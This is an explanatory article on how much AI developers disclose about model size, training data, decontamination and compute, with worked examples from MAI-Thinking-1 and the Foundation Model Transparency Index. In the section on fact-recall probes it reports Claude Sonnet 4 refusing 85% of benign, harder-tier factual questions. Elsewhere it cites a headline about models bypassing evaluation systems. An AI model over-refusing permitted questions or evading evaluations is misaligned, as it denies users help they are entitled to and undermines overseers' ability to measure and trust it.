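# What developers withhold about frontier reasoning models: parameters, tokenizer, training data, decontamination and compute

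## The facts at issue and how training produces them

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these by running text through the model, comparing each prediction with what came next, and shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through further training called reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The strongest systems for mathematics and programming are now reasoning models.

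Developers usually publish a new model with a system card (sometimes called a model card), which describes how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. A system card can be long and still omit how large the model is, what text it learned from, how the developer kept test questions out of that text, and how much computation it took to build the model. Each of these facts becomes fixed at a particular point in training, so they are easiest to understand by following one model from raw text to test score.

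The example here is MAI-Thinking-1, from Microsoft AI, the division of Microsoft that builds the company's own models. It is useful to outsiders because its technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026), contains many of the numbers that developers of stronger models tend to withhold. The model is not the strongest reasoning model of 2026, and Microsoft AI does not claim that it is.

### Building the base model

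A model works on numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A tokenizer is a fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and gives each a number. A token is often a word or part of one; a tokenizer might cut "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful". Microsoft AI used an existing OpenAI tokenizer, o200k_base, which has 200,019 entries. Microsoft AI's own tokenizer had given somewhat better results, but o200k_base was compatible with the tools the company already had. Two tokenizers can cut the same page into different numbers of tokens, so an outsider needs the model's tokenizer to convert token counts, prices and length limits into amounts of text.

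A language model processes each token in a series of steps called layers. In a conventional ("dense") model, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. Many recent models use a mixture of experts instead. Some of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them.

Suppose a model has one such layer with 8 experts of 10 million parameters each, and another 20 million parameters elsewhere that every token uses. The model stores 8 × 10 + 20 = 100 million parameters. The router picks 2 experts for each token, so each token uses only 2 × 10 + 20 = 40 million parameters. Different tokens may use different pairs of experts, and there are 28 possible pairs. If the model had 16 experts and still used 2 per token, it would store 180 million parameters but still use 40 million per token (leaving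 aside a slightly larger router).

A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes. Total parameters are all the numbers the model stores, and outsiders can use this count to work out how much memory a copy needs. Active parameters are those that process any one token, and outsiders can use this count to estimate the arithmetic per token. The expert layout (how many experts there are, how many each token uses, and which layers contain them) explains how the two counts are related, and anyone rebuilding the model needs it. MAI-Thinking-1 has 78 layers, and every second layer has 512 experts, of which each token uses 8. This gives the model 962 billion total parameters and 34.7 billion active ones, so each token uses under 4% of the total. Microsoft AI rounds the two counts to 1 trillion and 35 billion.

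Pretraining begins once the design is settled. In this first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion tokens. The token count matters to outsiders mainly because they can combine it with the number of active parameters to estimate how much computation the training took.

The data mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each kind of source. It helps an outsider judge where a model is likely to be strong or weak, because two models trained on the same number of tokens can turn out quite differently if one was trained mostly on program code and the other mostly on news. Code made up 54.6% of the pretraining data for Microsoft AI's model, scientific and technical material 15.8%, and general web text 14.9%. These shares depend on more than how much data the developer had. Microsoft AI held 8.1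 trillion unique tokens of web text and 7.4 trillion of code, yet it trained the model on more than three times as much code as web text.

A large collection of text will also contain test questions. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with a scoring rule. Microsoft AI observes that nearly every benchmark has been copied many times on the code-sharing site GitHub, typically with solutions. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in training data, and decontamination is the process of finding and removing them. Microsoft AI removed a major site for machine-learning datasets from its web data and searched the rest for near-copies of test material. It calls these methods effective but imperfect. Outsiders need to know what a developer did to decontaminate its data to tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

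The next stage, mid-training, is shorter and uses selected data and longer texts. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final stages, typically with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than the final stages. MAI-Thinking-1's mid-training fits that description. It used 3.55 trillion tokens, raised the share of science and mathematics from about 21% to 35%, and increased the length of text the model can handle at once from 16,384 to 262,144 tokens. Because usage of the term varies, a token count given without explanation may or may not include mid-training, which for this model changes the figure by about 12%.

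The model at this point is called the base model. It has learned a great deal and can plausibly continue almost any text, but it does not reliably work through problems or decline dangerous requests.

### Reinforcement learning and testing

The model learns those habits through reinforcement learning (RL). An RL task is a problem together with a check that rewards an answer. The check can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or run the code written for a programming problem against a set of tests. In Microsoft AI's main runs, the model wrote 128 attempts at each problem that was neither too easy nor too hard for it. Training then made the better-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely. Microsoft AI did not first show the base model worked examples of reasoning. The long chains of intermediate steps developed because they earned rewards.

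Microsoft AI ran this process three times from the same starting point to produce three specialists: one for science and competition programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on the specialists' written output and finished with a short round of RL. Much of what a system card later reports about safe behaviour results from the third specialist and that final round. Few of their tasks have an answer key, so the rewards came largely from other language models acting as judges. An answer that broke the safety policy got the minimum reward, however good it was otherwise.

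The RL tasks show outsiders which skills and refusals the developer trained for directly. They are also a second source of contamination, more direct than web text because each task comes with its answer. Microsoft AI's science and mathematics collection alone has more than 5 million tasks, and the company compared them with the benchmarks it reports results on and removed duplicates. Developers therefore have to decontaminate the pretraining data and the RL tasks separately, and an assurance about one does not cover the other.

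Developers test the model last, and its scores depend on everything described so far. Microsoft AI, for instance, reports 97.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, as the average of four runs under stated settings.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used across all stages of training. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation such as one addition or one multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10<sup>15</sup> is a 1 followed by 15 zeros, or a million billion. Adding one to the raised number multiplies the quantity by ten, so a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is ten times as large as one of 10<sup>23</sup>.

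Each of Microsoft AI's chips can perform 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, by the specification the company uses. Chips are idle much of the time, waiting for data or for one another, so a training run achieves only a share of peak speed. This share, called utilisation, is about 20% here. At that rate, one day of pretraining on 8,192 chips takes roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations (FLOP). Ignoring utilisation would overstate the total by a factor of five. RL adds more computation, much of it for writing the attempts. In Microsoft AI's largest RL job, 4,096 of 4,864 chips did only that. Outsiders use training compute to compare the scale of different models and to work out whether anyone else could afford to repeat the run.

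### Four degrees of openness

How many of these facts an outsider can learn depends on what the developer releases, and it is useful to distinguish four degrees.

An outsider who can use a model only through an interface sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. This is enough to ask the model questions and score its answers, but not to make some basic measurements. When Microsoft AI wanted to compare how well various models predict unseen text, it found that most interfaces do not allow this measurement, so its comparison with other developers covers only models whose parameters it could download.

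The next degree is a detailed report, in which the developer describes the parameters and the data but withholds them, so outsiders have to take the description on trust. MAI-Thinking-1 belongs roughly here. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, customers can use it in public preview on Microsoft's Foundry platform as of August 2026. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, an announcement of seven new models, Microsoft AI also promised that developers would be able to tune the weights. That would go beyond a plain interface, but tuning a model on someone else's computers does not by itself give outsiders the parameters.

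An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight reasoning models. Outsiders can count their parameters instead of relying on the developer's figure, and can train the models further for their own purposes.

A fully open model comes with its parameters, training data, code and recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the aim as access to "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency". A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a fully open mixture-of-experts model that has 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters and comes with checkpoints from every major stage.

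It would be convenient if each degree contained everything below it, but a model can be open in one respect and closed in another. OpenAI's larger open-weight model and MAI-Thinking-1 make a good pair:

| | MAI-Thinking-1 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Access | public preview through an interface | free download |
| Total and active parameters | 962 billion and 34.7 billion | 116.8 billion and 5.1 billion |
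| Experts used per token | 8 of 512 | 4 of 128 |
| Pretraining tokens | 30 trillion | "trillions" |
| Data mixture | percentages for seven kinds of source | a "focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge" |
| Hardware used | 8,192 GB200 chips, about 20% utilisation | 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s |

OpenAI's model is the better choice for examining how a model works internally, but Microsoft AI discloses more about its training data, although it too withholds the full list of its datasets and suppliers. Even two documents on the same model can differ in what they disclose. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, a short sheet for customers, has fields for training time and a public summary of the data, but both are marked as not supplied by the provider.

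Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents on 41 model releases against 24 requirements for disclosure about pretraining. Open-weight releases met 5.19 of them on average, and releases with substantial access to code and data met 16.07. Islam and Zaman point out that some of that gap follows from how the two groups were defined. A more informative finding is that 23 of the 27 open-weight releases gave the size of their training data, but none met the standard for disclosing its composition by subject.

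Even within a fully open release, some parts are more open than others. Anyone can download the training data for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss model family, but its developers ask users to accept a policy before downloading the parameters. *K2-Horizon*'s (2026) developers published its pretraining datasets as files. For the later stages, they published software that outsiders can use to regenerate the data, though the resulting text may not be exactly the same. "Open" therefore describes a particular fact or file more accurately than it describes a whole model.

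Outsiders want these facts so they can reproduce results and judge safety claims. Access to the model and the test settings may be enough to repeat Microsoft AI's 97.0% on AIME, but training a model that earns the same score would require nearly every fact in this section. OpenAI states that gpt-oss-120b stayed below the company's threshold for high biological and cyber risk even after its staff deliberately trained the model to be dangerous. Because the parameters are public, a well-equipped laboratory can attempt the same training and check the claim. Microsoft AI states that it filtered its training data for safety, but outsiders cannot inspect what the filter let through because the data are not public.

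## Checking what a developer has published

An outsider who wants one of these facts should first check whether the developer has published it. A model now comes with several documents, and they rarely contain the same information.

OpenAI's disclosures about how it trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are spread across several documents. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is three short paragraphs that describe the training data as "diverse datasets" and give no numbers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that European Union law requires, gives a rough size for the training text. A reader has to go to the launch announcement for the number of chips. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI said there that it had trained the model on more than 100,000 of them.

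### Building a table of disclosures

The search should therefore cover the system card, the technical report if there is one, the launch announcement, and any filings the law requires. It should also cover the interface documentation, which is written for programmers who send requests to the model and usually gives its prices and the longest text it accepts. The results go into a table with one entry per fact, and each entry gets one of four marks.

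"Stated" means the developer gives a figure or a definite description, as Microsoft AI does with its 34.7 billion active parameters. "Range" means the developer gives only limits. In the European form, for example, OpenAI ticked the box for "More than 10 trillion tokens" of text. The form has only three boxes and this one has no upper limit, so it would cover both Microsoft AI's 30 trillion tokens and a collection ten times as large. "Words only" means a description without numbers, such as "diverse datasets". "Absent" means the fact appears in none of the documents.

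Marking an item "absent" takes the most work because it requires checking every page. Searching for the model's name is not enough. In the MAI-Thinking-1 report, for example, the row with the exact parameter counts is labelled MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI's name for the base model. Searching for units ("billion", "B", "FLOP") and reading every table in the report is safer. Until someone has finished that search, the table of findings should record where they have looked. An explicit refusal by the developer to disclose the item takes less time to confirm.

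Every entry also needs a date. OpenAI added six items to the change log of Astra's system card in the 26 days after release. One corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions, because OpenAI had misconfigured the earlier test. Another added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A fact missing from the card on 3 September could have been added later, so a dated copy of each document is worth saving.

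It is unclear whether OpenAI's filing for GPT-6 Astra also describes GPT-6.2 Astra, a model mentioned in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. OpenAI states that the kinds and quantities of data in the filing apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but it does not define "lifecycle".

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the largest exercise of this kind, scored 13 developers on 100 items of disclosure. Two members of the team judged each item separately, and they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 judgments, about one in ten, even though their own team had written the criteria. Someone compiling a table alone is therefore likely to get some entries wrong.

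Wan and colleagues also built a search agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and compared its results with their own searches on six companies. The agent did well across all 100 items, finding extra information on an average of 13 items per company and missing information on 8. But on training data, computation and the other inputs to a model, it added at most one item per company and missed as many as eight. They think this is because facts about training are usually in a few documents that someone has to read in depth. The agent also returned passages that looked relevant but were not, so an expert still had to check its results.

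Asking the developer also helps. When the team sent each company its draft scores, the replies raised the average score by nearly ten points.

### Eight models compared

The table below covers eight models. The entries for the first three are based on what their developers have published. The other five are flagship models from 2025, and their entries come from the index, in which a developer earns a point for each item it discloses adequately.

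| Model | Date of evidence | Parameters | Training tokens | Data mixture | Compute for the final training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | no figure in the EU filing or the card's training section | range: over 10 trillion, text only | words only | range for chips: over 100,000 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI) | June 2026 | stated | stated | stated | chips and utilisation stated |
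| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2025 | stated | words only | words only | chip-hours stated |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 index | no point | no point | no point | no point |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 2025 index | no point | no point | no point | no point |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 2025 index | point | point | no point | no point, but chips and duration stated |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 index | point | point | no point | no point, but chip-hours stated |
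| Granite 3.3 (IBM) | 2025 index | point | point | point | point |

A developer can miss a point in the index and still have published some of the relevant information. The index has one item for all of a model's basic properties, including its size, its architecture, and the kinds of input and output it handles, and a developer that discloses all but one of these gets no point. Meta likewise has no point in the compute column for Llama 4's final run, but it gives 7.38 million chip-hours, from which an outsider can estimate the compute.

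Four of the eight models are free to download: gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 and Granite 3.3. Their developers all disclose the parameter count, which anyone could work out from the download anyway. Only IBM, which develops Granite, discloses the data mixture. Mozilla found a similar gap among newer models in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None of the sixteen notable open releases it checked came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. That finding covers only those sixteen releases, and fully open families such as Olmo 3 do publish their data.

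Wan and colleagues compared what developers disclosed with estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the scale of AI training. They found that developers disclosed the least about computation for the models that probably used the most.

None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Microsoft AI, which the index does not cover, at least describes how it looked for such overlap.

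Several of these models already have successors. In mid-November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of one widely used ranking. The rows for Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 are evidence of how the two companies behaved in 2025, but they don't establish what either has published about its newer models.

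### The MAI-Thinking-1 report

Among the 2026 reasoning models in the table, MAI-Thinking-1 has by far the most complete row. Its report, credited to the Microsoft AI Team, is more than a hundred pages long. It covers pretraining, reinforcement learning, evaluation, safety testing and the computer clusters, with appendices on how the company processed web pages, PDFs, books and code.

Microsoft AI also describes how it chose the final design, which is unusual. It lists a "ladder" of eight designs, from 3.9 billion to 1,015 billion total parameters, which it used to check whether a change that helped a small model still helped a larger one. It reports results for options it rejected, including two other ways of arranging the experts.

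The parameter table is easy to misread because the ladder's largest design, with 1,015 billion total parameters, is listed directly above the model Microsoft AI actually built, which has 962 billion. Copying the wrong row would overstate the total by more than 5%, and checking it against the abstract's rounded figure would not reveal the mistake.

Microsoft AI still withholds the parameters, the training data and the full list of datasets and suppliers. Developers often withhold that list. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals.

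Microsoft AI says it is open in order to encourage "a transparent and science-driven approach" to AI. It may also have a commercial reason, since it describes its training data as "enterprise-grade", a term firms use when selling to other firms. In the index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and want assurances in return. For Microsoft, this is only a plausible explanation, because the company declined to take part in the index in 2025 and so has no score.

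### How withholding became normal

A report like Microsoft AI's would have stood out less a few years ago. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters (175 billion) and the share of training text that came from each source. But in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, OpenAI said it would give no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. The report contained mostly test results and a system card, which is still what leading developers usually publish with a release.

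By 2025 some companies had standard wording for refusing to disclose information. For 27 of the 100 items in the index, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary and that it withholds it to protect its competitive position and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. It said that details of the training data could help someone plant harmful material in it, and that rivals could combine a count of operations with the parameter count and a summary of the data to work out how Google builds its models.

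Wan and colleagues point to two industry-wide pressures against disclosure. Copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data, and heavy spending on chips makes computation look like a competitive secret. These pressures don't fully explain what companies withhold, since IBM earned every point for training data and computation while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the variation results from each company's choices.

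### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and other universities started the index in 2023, and the third edition came out in December 2025. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses, and they include reasoning models. The 100 items, called indicators, are yes-or-no questions, so each company gets a score out of 100.

The third edition's main result is that the mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The exact mean is 40.69, which the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds to 41. The paper also gives Meta's score as 31 in one passage and 28 in another.

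The total score is a poor measure of how much a company discloses of what an outsider needs to reproduce or judge a model. Only 34 of the 100 indicators concern the inputs to a model, such as data, computation and code. Another 36 concern what happens after release, including usage policies and ways to report problems. A company can score respectably on those 36 and still disclose almost nothing about training. Anthropic scored 46 overall, by the paper's main account, but earned at most 3 of the 34 points for inputs.

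The results for particular groups of indicators are more useful. One group of five covers the training data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any third party has access to it, and whether it is described well enough for someone to rebuild it. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points in this group: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned one point each, for the size of their data.

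Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute for the final training run. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and Writer put its model's at $7 million to $8 million. They show that a company can disclose everything on the list and stay in business, but they had less to protect than a company that spends far more on a single model.

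The fall from 58 to 40 is not a direct measure of growing secrecy, because the indicators also changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change them. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered, and 9 stayed the same. Many became stricter. In earlier editions a developer could earn a point for a description as loose as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

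The companies also changed, and only nine appear in both editions. Seven of those scored lower in 2025, while Writer rose from 56 to 72 and IBM from 64 to 95. In 2024 every company wrote its own report for the index. In 2025 only seven of the 13 did, and the researchers wrote the other six reports from public sources. Those six companies scored about half as much on average as the seven that wrote their own, partly because companies writing their own reports often reveal things they have never published elsewhere.

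Several of these changes affected Mistral at once, and its score fell by 37 points, the largest drop. In 2024 Mistral submitted its own report, on a model that anyone could download. In 2025 the researchers wrote the report, on a model that Mistral kept closed. Some of the drop reflects a real change in Mistral's practice, but nobody can say how much.

Facts that a company disclosed one year and withheld the next are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute (6.00 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP) and the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens). In 2025 it disclosed neither figure for its newer model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no source in 2025. Changes in scoring cannot explain cases like these. But we can't tell from these examples how large the decline was across the industry.

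There does not seem to be a 2026 edition yet. In mid-October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 results as the latest and warned readers about the change in criteria. Wan and colleagues expect scores for training data to rise in the next edition, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary. Astra's summary is a reason to keep expectations modest, because its ticked box for "More than 10 trillion tokens" leaves the actual amount unknown, though even that is more than OpenAI gives in the training section of its system card.

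### Common misreadings

Large numbers in headlines are easy to misread. The two million tokens in AutoKaam's *2M-Token GPT-6 Torches Anthropic's Lead* (2026) are a context length, which is the amount of text a model can handle at once, and not the size of the model or the amount of text it learned from. These quantities can change separately. The context length of Microsoft AI's model grew sixteenfold during mid-training, while its parameter count did not change.

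Rumours are harder to check, because repetition can make them look well sourced. Lao Guo's Learning Space, in *What's Inside GPT‑6's 'Spud' Release?*, reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6 on 14 April 2026 with 5 to 6 trillion parameters, after training it on roughly 100,000 chips. AutoKaam, citing two other websites and "multiple AI research trackers", reported that pretraining had finished in March at a site in Texas and that the launch would come in May or June. OpenAI's own documents give 3 September as the release date of GPT-6 Astra.

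OpenAI later said that it had trained Astra in Texas on more than 100,000 chips, which resembles parts of the rumour. This does not support the rumoured parameter count, because a guess about the number of chips can be right even if a guess about the model's size in the same sentence is wrong. The only safe way to handle a figure like "5 to 6 trillion" is to trace each citation back to a document from the developer or an estimate with a published method. If the citations lead to neither, the figure should stay out of the table, however many sites repeat it.

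The third mistake is to turn a vague phrase into a number. OpenAI writes that it trained gpt-oss-120b on "trillions" of tokens. One reader might take that to mean 2 trillion and another 20 trillion. If both estimate training compute from their token counts, their estimates will differ by a factor of ten.

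## Parameter counts and expert layout

OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's prices, length limits and knowledge cut-off, but not its parameter count. Outsiders have to estimate it, and must first decide which count to estimate.

Memory use depends on total parameters, because every expert has to be loaded, including those a given token skips. At 16 bits each, a common format, gpt-oss-120b's 116.8 billion parameters would fill about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored the expert parameters at 4.25 bits each, which shrinks the file to about 65 gigabytes and lets the model run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Working out a model's parameter count from its memory use therefore also requires knowing the number of bits per parameter. Total parameters also seem to limit how many facts a model can store.

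Estimates of training compute should use active parameters, but developers count these slightly differently. A model uses one table to turn each input token into a list of numbers, and another to turn its final results into a score for each possible next token. OpenAI includes the second table but not the first in its figure of 5.1 billion active parameters for gpt-oss-120b. Including both would give about 5.7 billion.

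### Rebuilding Microsoft AI's count

Microsoft AI publishes enough about MAI-Thinking-1's layout for readers to recalculate both parameter counts by finding the size of each part and multiplying it by the number of copies.

Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of 6,656 numbers. The length of this list is the model's width. Most parameters are in grids that turn one list of numbers into another. For example, a grid that turns a list of 10 numbers into a list of 20 has 10 × 20 = 200 parameters.

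Before a token reaches the experts, the model compresses the vector that represents it from 6,656 numbers to 3,072. Each expert expands the 3,072 numbers to 10,240, combines those in pairs to get 5,120, and reduces these to 3,072. Each expert therefore has 3,072 × 10,240 + 5,120 × 3,072 parameters, or about 47.2 million. Each of 39 layers has 512 experts, so the experts have 942.2 billion parameters in total.

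The other parts are much smaller. Attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw on earlier tokens, is the largest of them.

| Part of the model | Copies and size | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 39 layers × 512 experts × 47.2 million | 942.2 | 14.7 |
| Attention | 78 layers × 149.9 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary sub-networks in the layers without experts | 39 layers × 132.9 million | 5.2 | 5.2 |
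| Compression before the experts and expansion after them | 39 layers × 40.9 million | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Token table (one table does both jobs) | 200,019 tokens × 6,656 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Routers | 39 layers × 3.4 million | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum before rounding | | 962.1 | 34.7 |

Both sums match the figures Microsoft AI reports, so the published layout and parameter counts are consistent. A misprint in either would have caused a mismatch. Confirming that Microsoft AI built the model it describes would require access to the parameters.

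Nearly all of the gap between the total and active parameter counts comes from the experts, because each token uses only one in 64 of them. If Microsoft AI had sent each token to 16 experts, the active count would be about 49 billion and the total would be the same.

Using a typical ratio to estimate a model's total parameter count from its active count, or the reverse, is risky because the ratio varies widely between models. Microsoft AI's test models all send each token to 8 of 512 experts, but the smallest has about 11 times as many total parameters as active ones, and the largest has about 28 times as many. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b is 23.

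Even the exact total and active parameter counts would not be enough to determine the expert layout. This model has 962.1 billion total and 34.7 billion active parameters. It uses one in 64 of its expert parameters per token and has 20 billion parameters outside the experts. A model with the same counts could instead use one in 32 and have about 5 billion outside the experts, or use one in 128 and have about 27 billion outside them. None of the methods below can distinguish these designs.

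### Serving speed and price

A larger model costs more to run and usually answers more slowly, so outsiders try to estimate a model's size from its speed and price. To produce a token for a single user, the provider's chips have to read every active parameter from memory. If the chips can read 8 trillion bytes a second and the user receives 100 tokens a second, they read at most 80 billion bytes per token. The model then has at most 80 billion active parameters if each takes up one byte, or 160 billion if each takes up half a byte.

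The outsider in this example had to guess the chips and the number format. Providers also process many users' requests together, so the requests share each read of the parameters, but this slows each user down by an unknown amount. In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens go to different experts, so a large group of requests may need most of the model, and speed then also depends partly on total parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of such estimates at more than a factor of two. The paper proposes a rival method, but the sources of error it lists (hardware, grouping of requests, number format and serving software) are real, and outsiders can see none of them.

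The layout also affects speed. Microsoft AI compared its design with one that has experts in every layer. The two needed almost the same amount of arithmetic to reach a given quality, but Microsoft AI's design took about 73% as long. The comparison measured training, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to serving.

Price depends on commercial decisions as well as these technical unknowns. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra at the standard rate, $25 for requests that can wait, and $100 in fast mode. Assuming that size rises in proportion to price could therefore produce three estimates for the same model, with the largest four times the smallest.

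### Recall of obscure facts

A newer method estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model can calculate 17 × 24 without having stored the answer, but it has to store the year a small museum opened. Storing a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, since nine yes-or-no choices distinguish 512 possibilities. In earlier experiments, models stored roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that can recall more such facts should therefore have more parameters.

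Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and later dropped 89 as ambiguous or wrong. Many ask when an institution was founded. Others give the name of a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Li put the questions to 93 open-weight models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

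score = 0.159 × log<sub>10</sub>(total parameters) + a constant

A model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. Li estimates the size of a closed model by measuring its score and finding the parameter count that matches that score on the line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which preceded GPT-6, scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters.

Using the line to estimate size from a score magnifies errors, because a difference of only five points doubles the estimate. To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. His 90% band runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it, or 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Some misses were larger, including a model with 70 billion parameters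 that the line put at about 490 billion. The error is probably also worse for the biggest models, because Li fitted the line with only two open models at the top of the range.

The method depends on recall not improving much for reasons other than size. Newer models do much better than older ones of the same size on many reasoning tests, so those tests are poor measures of size. Li found no clear improvement in factual recall at a given size among 100 open models released from 2023 to 2026. This is one of his better-supported results. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) tried to overturn an earlier version of the finding in several ways and could not.

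The evidence that recall measures total rather than active parameters is weaker. Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores among mixture-of-experts models, while active parameters explained 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that most of the models in the first version had similar active parameter counts, which makes any relationship harder to see. When they compared typical errors in predicted size instead, the error was only about 13% larger for active parameters than for total parameters.

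Reasoning models complicate size estimates because the score depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, turning reasoning on raised the score by 17.3 points. On Li's line, that gain corresponds to a twelvefold difference in size, although the parameters are the same. The average gain across 30 pairs was only 2.3 points, and some models scored lower with reasoning on.

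Refusals can distort the estimates just as much, because a model that declines to answer gets no credit even if it has stored the fact. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would imply that it is about 22 times smaller. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions on one of the harder tiers, compared with 15% for its predecessor. Li sensibly treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds, but the method then gives little information about how large those models are.

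The estimates have also changed a great deal with the scoring. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Li put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found two problems. The paper described a penalty for wrong answers that could push a model's score on a tier below zero, but the code rounded negative scores up to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more, and it inflated the estimates for models at the top of the line. They also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems changed the estimates as follows:

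| Model | Actual total | Li, first version | Sturb and LawrenceC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 424 billion | 760 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 0.68 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

The corrected line fits the open models less closely than the original, and its 90% band for GPT-5.5 runs from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC say they are not confident in the 1.5 trillion estimate either. They think the underlying idea is sound, but they take the size of the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices.

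Li replied that he had produced the paper in about four days with AI agents and without outside review. When he tried other reasonable scoring choices, his estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. His revised version, which gives the 4.7 trillion estimate, drops the penalty for wrong answers and reports ranges. The method can distinguish a model with 50 billion parameters from one with 5 trillion, provided neither refuses often, but it can't distinguish 2 trillion from 5 trillion.

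### Output scores and the model's width

The most precise of these methods gives only a model's width. This is the length of the list of numbers that the model's last calculation turns into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In MAI-Thinking-1, 6,656 numbers determine 200,019 scores, so the scores can't all vary freely.

In a model with a width of 2, every list of scores is a mixture of the same two lists, however large the vocabulary. Once an outsider has two lists that are not multiples of each other, any further list is a combination of them. With a width of 6,656, the outsider can collect up to 6,656 lists before every new one is a combination of those already collected. This maximum is called the rank, and it equals the width.

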